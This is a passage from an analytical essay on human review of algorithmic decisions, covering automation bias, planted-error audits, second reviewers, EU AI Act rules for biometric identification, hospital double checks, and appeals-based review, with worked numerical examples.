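The threshold may be part of the explanation. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A formula can rank people well and still do badly if it is too strict, because it then recommends bail for many people who would have behaved well without it. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by having the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge. A court with a tool like Dane County's might therefore gain more from moving the threshold than from asking judges to follow the tool more closely.

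### How far the results carry over to other offices

Neither the laboratory evidence nor most of the field evidence shows reviewers simply deferring to algorithms. Few participants in the mock trials accepted a wrong rating outright, the hotline workers often departed from wrong scores, and *Man and machine* found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. Catalonia's prison officials may be an exception, though their override rate alone doesn't show that they are.

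Laboratory and field results differ on how much damage a wrong output does. In the mock trials, it led many people away from the right answer, whereas at the hotline, a score that was too low apparently made no difference to how often workers investigated the most serious cases. The hotline workers were experienced and could check other sources, while the mock-trial participants had only a few witness statements and could not look for more.

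Judges are also unusually free to disagree with recommendations. Even so, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found in a natural experiment that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This is compatible with the small overall effect in Dane County, because a strong influence on borderline cases can have little effect on the average over all cases. A judge who follows the recommendation may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime. Employees whose managers discourage overrides, as some did in Polish job centres, probably feel more pressure to follow recommendations.

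Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could find it. In prediction, where nobody can know the answer yet, people more often distrust the machine after seeing it fail. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites an experiment on electronic prescribing in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the system gave wrong advice. Checking a payslip or a citation is closer to prescribing than to predicting a crime, so the bail studies offer little reassurance to offices that do such checks.

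### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the *prevalence effect*. Searchers who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need a stronger signal before they report something.

Needing a stronger signal is partly rational. Suppose the address on a claim doesn't match the one on the payslip. Say this happens in 60% of files with a wrong output and 10% of files with a correct one. The chance that an output with a mismatch is wrong then depends on how common errors are in the pile:

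| Share of outputs in the pile that are wrong | Chance that one with a mismatch is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 28% | 70% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 6% |

A reviewer who acts only when an output is probably wrong would act on the mismatch in the first pile and ignore it in the other two. She should at least investigate it in all three, because doing so may take little time and a missed error may do serious harm. But after 50 harmless mismatches in a row, she may stop investigating them.

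The first two rows match the agency with 1,200 reviewer hours, where about 28% of the outputs that reach full review are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. Good routing therefore saves time and also lets reviewers find errors often enough to keep looking.

Sample audits have the opposite problem, because an auditor who reads outputs that passed the first stage will find few errors. If she misses some of them, the estimated error rate will be too low. The rule of three needs the same correction. When an auditor reads *n* random outputs, finds no errors, and would recognise a share *c* of any that were there, the true error rate could still be as high as about

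3 ÷ (*n* × *c*)

For 2,000 outputs, an auditor who recognises only 60% of errors raises the limit from 0.15% to 0.25%.

Improving the model can make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors, but this is no reason to keep a bad model. Suppose people review all 10,000 outputs, the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%. They would miss 40 errors instead of 100. The office should still expect its reviewers to become less alert, so last year's catch rate may no longer apply.

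### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy Green considers promising is having reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. He cites two experiments in which prompting people to decide first improved the result. In the mock trials, deciding first improved only the initial judgment, and most of the benefit disappeared when people saw the wrong rating.

The first answer is therefore most useful if the office follows up on it, for example by asking for a reason when a reviewer changes her answer after seeing the score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* goes further and suggests that the person decide, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle disagreements. Judges who decide before drafting also have a record of their own view to compare with the machine's text.

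None of these studies reports how much reviewer time the procedure takes. If a reviewer would read the whole file anyway, writing down an answer might take a minute. For the agency's 1,060 full reviews a month, that comes to about 18 hours, or 1.5% of its capacity. The procedure adds much more time where reviewers currently only check a finished draft. If checking takes ten minutes and deciding from scratch takes 30, the same staff can handle a third as many cases. Judging first therefore suits the second stage better than the brief check that every case gets.

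### Explaining the output

In the evidence Green collected, explanations of an algorithm's predictions didn't improve people's use of them, and sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. In one study this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. This research dates from 2021 or earlier, so newer kinds of explanation might do better. Many regulators hope that explanations will help reviewers notice errors. Colorado's law, for example, requires that the reviewer have information about the principal factors behind an output.

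The hotline's tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the values behind the score. Someone who knew a family had five earlier referrals would have noticed if the tool showed zero. But workers might also have trusted the displayed values and stopped opening the records, which held the correct information.

It may therefore help to show the reviewer facts she can check instead of an argument for the score. "Earlier referrals: 0", with a link to the record, takes a few seconds to verify. A paragraph explaining why the family is low-risk takes longer to read and gives her less to compare with the file. If she needs 30 seconds to check each of five values, these checks would take about 44 hours a month across the agency's full reviews.

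### Written reasons for either decision

Some agencies require a written justification or a supervisor's approval to override the output but nothing to accept it. This protects against careless overrides, which the bail study found were common, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice, especially in rushed claim reviews. Green lists these requirements among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

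The field evidence is ambiguous about whether requiring a second person's approval discourages changes. Officials using RisCanvi need a second person to validate a change, and they rarely make changes. The hotline's workers needed a supervisor's approval but still dropped a third of the cases labelled mandatory. The requirement evidently doesn't stop people who have good grounds to disagree and a supervisor who will listen.

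Requiring a short note for either decision would remove the incentive to agree and might also make reviewers more careful. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions. At two minutes each, notes on the agency's full reviews would take about 35 hours a month, or 3% of its capacity.

The note should name something in the file, such as "the March payslip shows £900", because a reviewer can write "output appears correct" without opening the file. Supervisors could then check a few notes against the files. If reviewers start to paste in the same sentence or have a language model write it, the notes will take up time without showing that anyone read the file.

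### Planted errors

Airports measure screeners' attention directly, using software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, she learns that it was a test, and if she doesn't, the system records a miss. The airport can then estimate how many real weapons its screeners would catch, even though real weapons hardly ever appear.

An agency could do the same with files by mixing, say, 50 fictitious files with wrong outputs and 50 with correct ones into the full-review queue each month. It would then learn how often reviewers override each kind, which it can't tell from the ordinary override rate. It could also present this sort of evidence to the public under Green's proposal.

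If reviewers caught 35 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 56% to 81%. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline in the team's work, but it is little use for judging any one person, because each of the eight reviewers would see only about six planted errors a month. At 30 minutes per file, reviewing the 100 files would take 50 hours and raise the agency's utilisation from 86% to 90%, not counting the time needed to write them.

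The more closely the planted errors resemble real mistakes, the better the test. If they are all obvious misreadings of payslips, the catch rate will be high even if reviewers miss every subtler problem. Copies of real errors found through appeals or audits, with names and other personal details changed, would be more realistic. The system must also prevent planted decisions from triggering payments or letters, and keep the planted files out of the agency's statistics.

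Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the gain depends on how common errors already are. In the full-review queue, where 28% of outputs are already wrong, 50 more errors would make little difference. In a sample audit of 300 outputs that passed the first stage, perhaps eight would be wrong. Adding 30 planted errors would raise the share of wrong outputs from under 3% to more than 11% and take about 15 hours. The audit team would subtract the planted errors before estimating the real error rate, and could use the share of planted errors caught to correct that estimate for errors the auditor missed.

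Courts can't easily use this method, since nobody can put a fictitious defendant in a bail hearing. They can still withhold the score at random, as Dane County did. This shows whether a judge decides differently when she sees the score, but not how many errors she catches.

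## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

The EU AI Act is based on the assumption that two people check a machine better than one. Article 14(5) covers *remote biometric identification*, such as a camera system that identifies faces in a crowd. Recital 17 on the European Commission's AI Act site describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The Commission excludes face recognition that unlocks a phone and cameras at stadium entrances that people have to step in front of to get in.

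According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance website, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of the technology, so this exception could cover much of its use.

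The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields affected.

Article 14(5) doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. It also lets the second person block a wrong identification but not reinstate a correct one that the first person rejected.

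### Both must approve, or either may

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how organisations combine the judgments of people who make mistakes. They had investment projects in mind, but the reasoning also fits a benefit office. Suppose each of two reviewers approves a certain kind of claim with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

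chance of approval if both must approve = *p*²

chance of approval if either may approve = *p*(2 − *p*)

The second formula adds the chance that the first reviewer approves, *p*, to the chance that she refuses and her colleague approves, (1 − *p*)*p*.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, 900 valid and 100 invalid, and each reviewer approves 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones.

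| Rule | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims approved | Readings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 90 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Both must approve | 171 | 4 | 1,830 |
| Either may approve | 9 | 36 | 1,170 |

Requiring two approvals prevents most wrong payments but almost doubles the wrong refusals. Letting either reviewer approve does the reverse. It also takes far less time here, because the second reviewer reads only the 170 claims the first refused, instead of the 830 she approved.

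Letting either reviewer approve a claim gives a different result from requiring both to approve it only when the reviewers disagree. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between these rules therefore depends on whether the disputed cases are worth approving on average. In this office, the reviewers would disagree on 194 claims, of which 162 are valid and 32 are invalid. The office should let either reviewer approve unless a wrong payment does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

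To correct an error that the first reviewer accepted, a second reviewer must be allowed to override the output on her own. In Catalonia's prisons, the second reviewer validates changes to the risk rating. This may stop a bad override, but it doesn't correct a wrong rating that the first official confirmed.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could in theory sort cases perfectly if each did even slightly better than chance and their mistakes were independent. The only obstacle would then be the cost of employing them. But two people reading the same file are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

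### The errors that are left are the hard ones

At the invented agency, 300 wrong outputs a month reach full review. The first reader corrects 240 and accepts the other 60. A second full reading of all 1,060 files would take another 530 hours, which the agency could instead spend reviewing outputs that the brief check let through.

| Use of 530 hours | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Second reader who catches 80% of what the first missed | 48 |
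| Second reader who catches 30% of what the first missed | 18 |
| Full review of 1,060 random unflagged outputs | 19 |

A second reading is clearly a better use of time than reading unflagged files at random if the readers' mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second reading is no better, and the agency could also use the random reading to estimate how much it misses in its brief check.

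A second reader can be as good as the first and still catch only 30% of the errors the first one missed. Suppose 214 of the 300 errors are so plain that every reader catches them, while the other 86 are subtle and each reader catches 30% of those. The first reader corrects the 214 plain errors and 26 subtle ones, or 240 in total. The second reader works alone from a clean copy of the file, but the 60 remaining errors are all subtle, so she corrects 18 of them.

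If second readers also wrongly reversed 5% of the correct outputs, they would add 38 errors. The independent reader would still correct ten more errors than they added, but the other would add more than they corrected. Random reading would do even worse at that rate, adding about 52 errors and correcting 19.

The agency doesn't have time for any of these options in full, because they would bring its workload to 1,560 hours a month and it has 1,200. If it let utilisation rise to 95%, it would have time for about 220 second readings. These would correct at most ten errors, or about four if the second readers tend to miss the same errors as the first.

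Shared blind spots can also mislead a manager who uses two readers to estimate how many errors remain. The usual method multiplies the number of errors each reader found and divides by the number both found. If there are 300 errors and two independent readers each find 240, with 192 in common, the estimate is 240 × 240 ÷ 192 = 300. If the readers share blind spots and have 222 in common, the estimate falls to 259. Together they have found 258, so the manager would conclude that about one error is left, when there are 42.

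### When each can rely on the other

People may also work differently once they know someone else will check. In the 1985 working paper version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be. Even when everyone worked equally hard, reviewers whose approvals needed a colleague's agreement rationally set a lower bar than those who could approve alone.

Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort on a shared task *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it in a simulated chemical plant control room. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did three tasks at once. One was to monitor an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and its own planned actions. To check a report fully, participants had to open two sets of raw data.

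Some participants worked alone. The others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same reports and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result. Over 144 reports, people working alone made 112 full checks on average, while people with a partner made 85. A pair checked 125 reports, counting each report that at least one member checked. This was not significantly more than one person checked alone, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

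If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and had skipped reports independently, together they would have checked about 137 reports. The gap between the groups widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the results show how often people checked but not whether they would catch an error.

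Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. In its two experiments, people who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment with 46 people, also found that partners who did not expect individual feedback checked less.

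Even a small drop in the first reader's effort could cancel the benefit of a second review at the invented agency. Suppose she relaxes because a colleague will also look, and corrects 210 of the 300 wrong outputs (70%) instead of 240 (80%). If the colleague catches 30% of the remaining 90, the pair corrects 237, three fewer than one careful reader would alone.

These were short laboratory tasks, and a student in a simulated control room has less at stake than an official who signs a decision. However, Cymek and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one of them on aircrews, that also found no obvious advantage for teams in avoiding errors with automated systems.

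### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

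The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was *primed*, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence her answer, for instance by reading out the dose she had calculated. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checking had no significant association with errors for these doses. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with double-checking, with a range from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore suggests that primed checks achieve little, but it included too few independent checks to show much about them. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

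Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that didn't require it, and these had 29% lower odds of an error. The second check may have helped because nurses asked for it when something looked odd, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies and rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. In a small simulation, 33% of nurse pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of nurses who checked alone. But the pairs were handling insulin and the others a sedative, so the drug may explain some of the difference.

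In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, responded to a review of double checks by advising providers to use them selectively. That advice seems right, because the weak results come mostly from studies that didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

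A second nurse's signature doesn't show that the double check was done in full. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available colleagues among the causes. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioids to patients, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check.

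### Two people looking at the same face

The EU's rule concerns a task that people find difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software searched a large database and listed possible matches, and a person decided whether the applicant was among them. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces and more than 60% of the time with children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

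People do better when they compare just two photographs, but still make many mistakes. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), labels on some pairs of photographs gave a computer's verdict, while labels on others said it had reached none. Without a verdict, participants recognised 74% to 88% of true matches and 40% to 69% of mismatches, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse when the verdict was wrong.

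As a rough estimate, if one person wrongly accepts 31% to 60% of mismatches, requiring two people to confirm each match independently would reduce that to 10% to 36%. But the share of true matches rejected would rise from 12–26% to 23–45%. With the machine's suggestion on the screen, people would probably accept more mismatches and more true matches, and two officers looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

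A human check can make a very accurate system less accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people working with a simulated face recognition system did worse than the system alone. They overturned correct answers and missed real errors. If a system gets 999 of 1,000 comparisons right, a person who reverses 1% of its correct answers adds about ten errors and can fix only one.

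A human reviewer can contribute more when the system is less reliable, for example with poor images. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) notes that people also do worse with such images, and with photographs of people of a race other than their own. In those cases, the second officer may share a weakness with both the first officer and the machine.

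The evidence is better for combining judgments that people make separately. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) reports benefits from averaging the answers of teams of two to twelve people, drawn by computer from 95 participants. The team members never worked together, so nobody could copy a colleague or leave the work to someone else. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026) reports that combining several decisions by the same person also helps, so some errors must be momentary slips that the same person can correct by looking again.

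These experiments did not test two officers who both had to confirm a machine's match. They support having people judge separately more than the Act's requirement that both agree to the match, because averaging those judgments can also preserve a correct match that one person would have rejected.

### When a second reading is worth the time

The second reader should decide without knowing the first reader's verdict. Sending her only the 820 files in which the first reader accepted the output would save 120 hours, but it would reveal that verdict. The agency could therefore mix in some of the 240 files in which the first reader overrode the output, much as DWP mixes control cases into its referrals.

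The first reader should not know which of her files a colleague will also read. The agency could choose those files after she submits her answers, and tell both readers that it will record each person's misses. Cymek's results suggest that individual feedback would reduce social loafing, though they don't show how long the effect would last in an office.

Two people who read the same evidence separately will still miss the subtle errors, so it helps if the second person has different information or skills. Suppose 20 of the agency's 60 missed errors come from false payslips that look genuine. Rereading a false payslip won't expose it, but a ten-minute call to the employer might. If 600 files contain payslips, calling about all of them takes 100 hours. If the calls expose 80% of the false payslips, the agency can correct 16 errors, almost as many as the second reader with shared blind spots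 corrects in 530 hours. Similarly, Wingate's second clerk contributes most when she reads the case file and the cited cases instead of rereading the draft.

The office can also reserve the second reading for the cases that most need it, as MASAI did with the highest-scoring mammograms. Reviewers should be able to ask for one too, since an unsure reviewer knows something the model's score may not reflect.

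The office needs to set a rule for disagreements before they arise, or the senior person's view will probably prevail whatever the evidence. It could choose the less harmful mistake, for example by paying a small advance that it can recover later. Where either mistake is serious, it could send disagreements to a third reviewer who doesn't know who said what. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, this would leave about 25 wrong refusals and ten wrong approvals among the 1,000 benefit claims, compared with 90 and 20 for one reviewer. It would also take 2,194 reviews instead of 1,000, so an overloaded office could do it only for a small group of cases.

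## Can human review wait until someone appeals?

A second reviewer helps most when she knows something the first one didn't, and the person affected by a decision often does. A claimant may know that the £900 on her March payslip included two months' back pay. She will also study her own case without being paid. In the human-on-appeal design that Cohen and colleagues propose, the machine decides every case, and the people affected choose which cases a human reviews.

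One of their main reasons is that reviewing only appeals takes less of reviewers' time. Suppose that 3,000 of the invented agency's 10,000 monthly outputs are refusals, and that these include 250 of the 500 errors. If 30% of the wrongly refused people and 4% of the rightly refused appeal, reviewers receive 185 cases. At half an hour each and with their usual success rate of 80%, they correct 60 errors in about 93 hours. When the agency routed outputs to reviewers by score, they needed 1,020 hours to correct 220. Reviewing only appeals therefore corrects about three times as many errors per hour, but it leaves 440 of the 500 errors in place, including all 250 wrong approvals.

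An appellant can also raise facts that the model's designers left out because they rarely matter. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a reviewer could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where organs take unusually long to arrive. If similar facts keep coming up, the designers can add them to the model.

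People may also trust a process more if they can object to its results. Cohen and colleagues give the example of software that chooses which embryo to implant. A young patient may accept its choice because she can try again, while an older one with few eggs left may want an embryologist to check it.

Finally, Cohen and colleagues argue that people often make decisions worse when they take part from the start, because they are less consistent than algorithms and may act on biased information. But people would hear the appeals too. They may do better there if the appellant brings new facts and if they have more time for each case. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence directly compares ways of involving people, so their case rests largely on an analogy with courts.

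### What to copy from the courts

Appeal courts decide some questions afresh, and on others they reverse the lower court only for clear error. Cohen and colleagues would choose between these standards according to whether people or machines are better at the question. If software is better than people at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, the reviewer should correct only clear errors. If the complaint is that the model is unfair or measures the wrong thing, the reviewer should consider the question afresh.

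Deferring to the model makes sense only if the reviewer has no more information than the model had. If the claimant sends a letter from her employer explaining the back pay, the model's output deserves no special weight on that point, because the model never processed the letter. A clear-error standard might also conflict with Colorado's law, which requires reviewers not to default to the output.

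An organisation also has to choose who hears the appeals. It could send all appeals about one model to the same team, much as US patent appeals go to one specialised court. That team could also consider similar cases together. Cohen and colleagues mention a hospital algorithm that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients. A reviewer with a single patient's file might see nothing wrong, but the bias could become obvious across many files. Reviewers could also miss the pattern in the agency's errors with foreign documents. If 16 of those applicants appeal and the agency splits the appeals among eight reviewers, each reviewer sees two, which could easily look like coincidence.

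The organisation must also decide how easy an appeal should be. It can discourage weak appeals with a fee or a penalty, or by letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. If it worries that only wealthy or well-informed people will appeal, it can provide free assistants or pay people who win. Cohen and colleagues would base this decision partly on whether the people affected can judge how strong their own case is.

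### Why the right people might appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives an economic reason for relying on the losing side to start a review. Litigants often know when a court has made a mistake, so if they bring the appeals, the higher court can use that knowledge and hear only some of the cases. That may be cheaper than making every trial more accurate.

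The argument works if an appeal is worth its cost only to people with a wrong decision:

chance of reversal if the decision was right × benefit < cost of appealing < chance of reversal if the decision was wrong × benefit

Suppose the office refuses an advance of £400, and appeal reviewers reverse 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth £320 on average to someone wrongly refused and £40 to someone rightly refused. If the time, trouble and fees of appealing amount to £100, only those wrongly refused will appeal. In *Appealing judgments* (2000), Daughety and Reinganum summarise this result as requiring an appeals court more accurate than the trial court and a suitable fee or subsidy.

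The first assumption is that people can tell whether the decision was wrong. The claimant with the back pay probably can. A job applicant whom a tool ranked 200th out of 300 can't, because she hasn't seen the other applications. If people who were refused an advance knew only that 15% of refusals are wrong, they would all put their chance of reversal at 20.5%, which makes an appeal worth £82. They would all appeal if it cost £50, and none would if it cost £100.

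The reviewers also have to be good at telling right decisions from wrong ones. If they reverse 10% of the machine's refusals whatever the evidence, an appeal is worth £40 to everyone, and no fee can separate people who were wrongly refused from those who were rightly refused.

The inequality also assumes that costs and benefits are similar for everyone. An accountant may fill in the form in an hour, but someone with two jobs and poor English may need a day off and a friend to translate. Small sums also discourage appeals. If the advance were £40 instead of £400, a wrongly refused claimant would expect to gain £32 from an appeal that costs £100. An office could make thousands of such errors without any of the claimants having a financial reason to appeal.

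The most disputed assumption is that reviewers infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If reviewers knew that only wrongly refused people appealed, they could reverse every appealed refusal without opening the file. Rightly refused people would then appeal too, and an appeal would no longer show that the refusal was wrong. Daughety and Reinganum point out that Shavell knew this and assumed that the appeals court would ignore the information. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell defended the assumption against criticism from Edward Schwartz.

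In a busy office, I would worry more about the opposite inference, that a reviewer who has seen many hopeless appeals might assume the next one is hopeless too. The office could mix some unappealed refusals into her files so that she doesn't know which people objected. She would have to record a first view before reading any appeal letter, because the letter would show her that the person had appealed.

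### A short look before a full appeal

Even if appeals sort cases perfectly, people may bring too many or too few. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, notes that appellants don't pay the court's costs or the other side's, which encourages too many appeals. About three-quarters of US appeals fail. But an appellant may also gain nothing from the benefits her win brings to others. If her appeal exposes a software fault that affects 5,000 other claimants, she gets only her own £400. An office that wants to find such faults has reason to subsidise appeals.

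Shavell suggests letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether to hear the case. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. With these numbers, the best choice depends on the appellant's initial chance of success as follows:

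| Initial chance of reversal | Best choice for society |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 23% | No appeal |
| About 23% to 69% | Preliminary review first |
| Above about 69% | Full appeal at once |

A benefit office could offer a similar choice between a ten-minute check and a full review. The short check would suit someone who thinks the system misread a number. It would be riskier for a claimant with a good case and a badly written letter, because in Shavell's model a negative preliminary review ends the appeal. The office could reduce this risk by phoning the claimant before it turns her down.

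Appeals might also prevent mistakes. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to make better initial decisions. That threat can't influence a model, so it has to influence the people who choose the model's threshold and pay for its maintenance. They may hardly notice it if another department handles and pays for the appeals.

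### One denial in 320

People in the US rarely appeal when a health insurer denies a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 19% of claims for care from providers in their networks in 2024, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about one in 320.

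KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its own counts give 63%. Either way, people who appealed won more than a third of the time. Insurers decide these appeals themselves. Customers who lose can sometimes appeal to an independent reviewer, but they did so for only 4% of the upheld denials. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had this right.

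The figures don't show that 85 million people gave up on a good case, because some denials concerned duplicate claims or missing information. A doctor's office may have sent in a new claim, which the insurer then paid. The figures also include denials made by people, not just by machines. Still, in the same survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. An insurer that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would miss most of them unless nearly all the unappealed denials were correct.

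Social media users have had trouble with appeals too. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes research by Myers West, who found that most platforms let users appeal the removal of their posts, but the 230 users in her survey who had appealed found the process difficult. Others complained that nobody answered or that no human was involved. According to Cohen and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act also calls for a way to settle such disputes out of court, which gives users another option when the platform stands by its decision.

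### What a reversal rate can and can't tell you

We can't tell from the insurance figures how many denials were wrong, even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% of denials (about 97,000 mistakes), if every wrongly denied customer appealed, to 99.8%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. We can't assume that more than a third of all denials were wrong, or about 30 million, because people who appeal differ from people who don't.

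A higher reversal rate can even belong to the better office. In this example, two offices each refuse 10,000 people, and their appeal reviewers never make a mistake:

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 200 (40%) | 300 (10%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 95 (1%) | 700 (10%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 68% | 30% |
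| Wrong refusals left in place | 300 | 2,700 |

An office that explains its refusals clearly can have a higher reversal rate than one that sends everyone the same vague letter, even if it makes no more mistakes. Clear explanations help people see whether the office made a mistake, so those who appeal are more likely to be right. A minister who compared only reversal rates could therefore wrongly favour the office that sends vague letters.

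Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials in 2023, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, and 66% in 2024. Insurers may have made fewer mistakes, customers may have brought weaker appeals, or insurers may have judged appeals more strictly.

Reversals are still useful for identifying the kinds of errors that occur. If 40 successful appeals in a month all concern back pay, the office should fix how its model handles back pay, whatever the overall error rate is.

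### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system that used an algorithm to flag unemployment claims as fraudulent. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on whether people should have a right to appeal to a human, reports that MiDAS flagged 40,195 claims over the next two years. About 85% of these findings, or roughly 34,000, were false. Michigan imposes large fines for unemployment fraud, and the state unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

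These people had a lot to gain from an appeal, so by Shavell's reasoning they should have been among the most likely to file one. But even if half of them had appealed and won, 17,000 false findings would have remained. An agency that earns money from its mistakes also has little incentive to make appeals easy.

Auditing a small random sample would have exposed the problem. If a reviewer had checked 100 of the findings, about 85 would probably have been false, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 91% for the share of all findings that were false. At an hour each, the checks would have taken one person less than three weeks.

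When people worked with MiDAS, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. Psyche treats this as a warning against relying on human review, since the result is not much better than a coin toss. The error rate was also about half that of the algorithm alone, but the staff may have handled different claims, so the comparison doesn't show how much they improved the result. If they had achieved the same rate on the 40,195 algorithmic findings, about 16,500 fewer people would have been falsely accused. Even 44% is too high an error rate for a fraud system to be used, with or without an appeal.

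### A right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible reasons for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none justifies a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. It would apply mainly where institutions make many decisions and have plenty of past data, as in welfare, hiring and bail.

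He mentions that Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions, and found far fewer defective pipes.

Psyche adds two objections to individual appeals. First, they can increase the number of errors. Suppose an exam board issues 1,000 grades, of which 50 are too low. Twenty of those students appeal, and so do 200 students whose grades were correct. If reviewers correct 80% of the wrong grades they review and raise 10% of the correct ones, they fix 16 errors and add 20. Second, families with money and confidence are more likely to appeal, so appeals can widen the gap between rich and poor students even when reviewers treat each case fairly.

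These arguments are stronger against relying on appeals alone than against having appeals at all. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, about one in ten of the people it gives a 90% chance of fraud will not have committed it. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into it and discovered the error. Better calibration would make such errors rarer, but someone would still need to review the files of people who were wrongly flagged.

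The research on people making algorithms less accurate is also mostly about people who add their own judgment, whereas an appellant who sends in a missing document adds evidence. If poorer people appeal less often, the office can help them appeal, or it can review some of their cases without an appeal.

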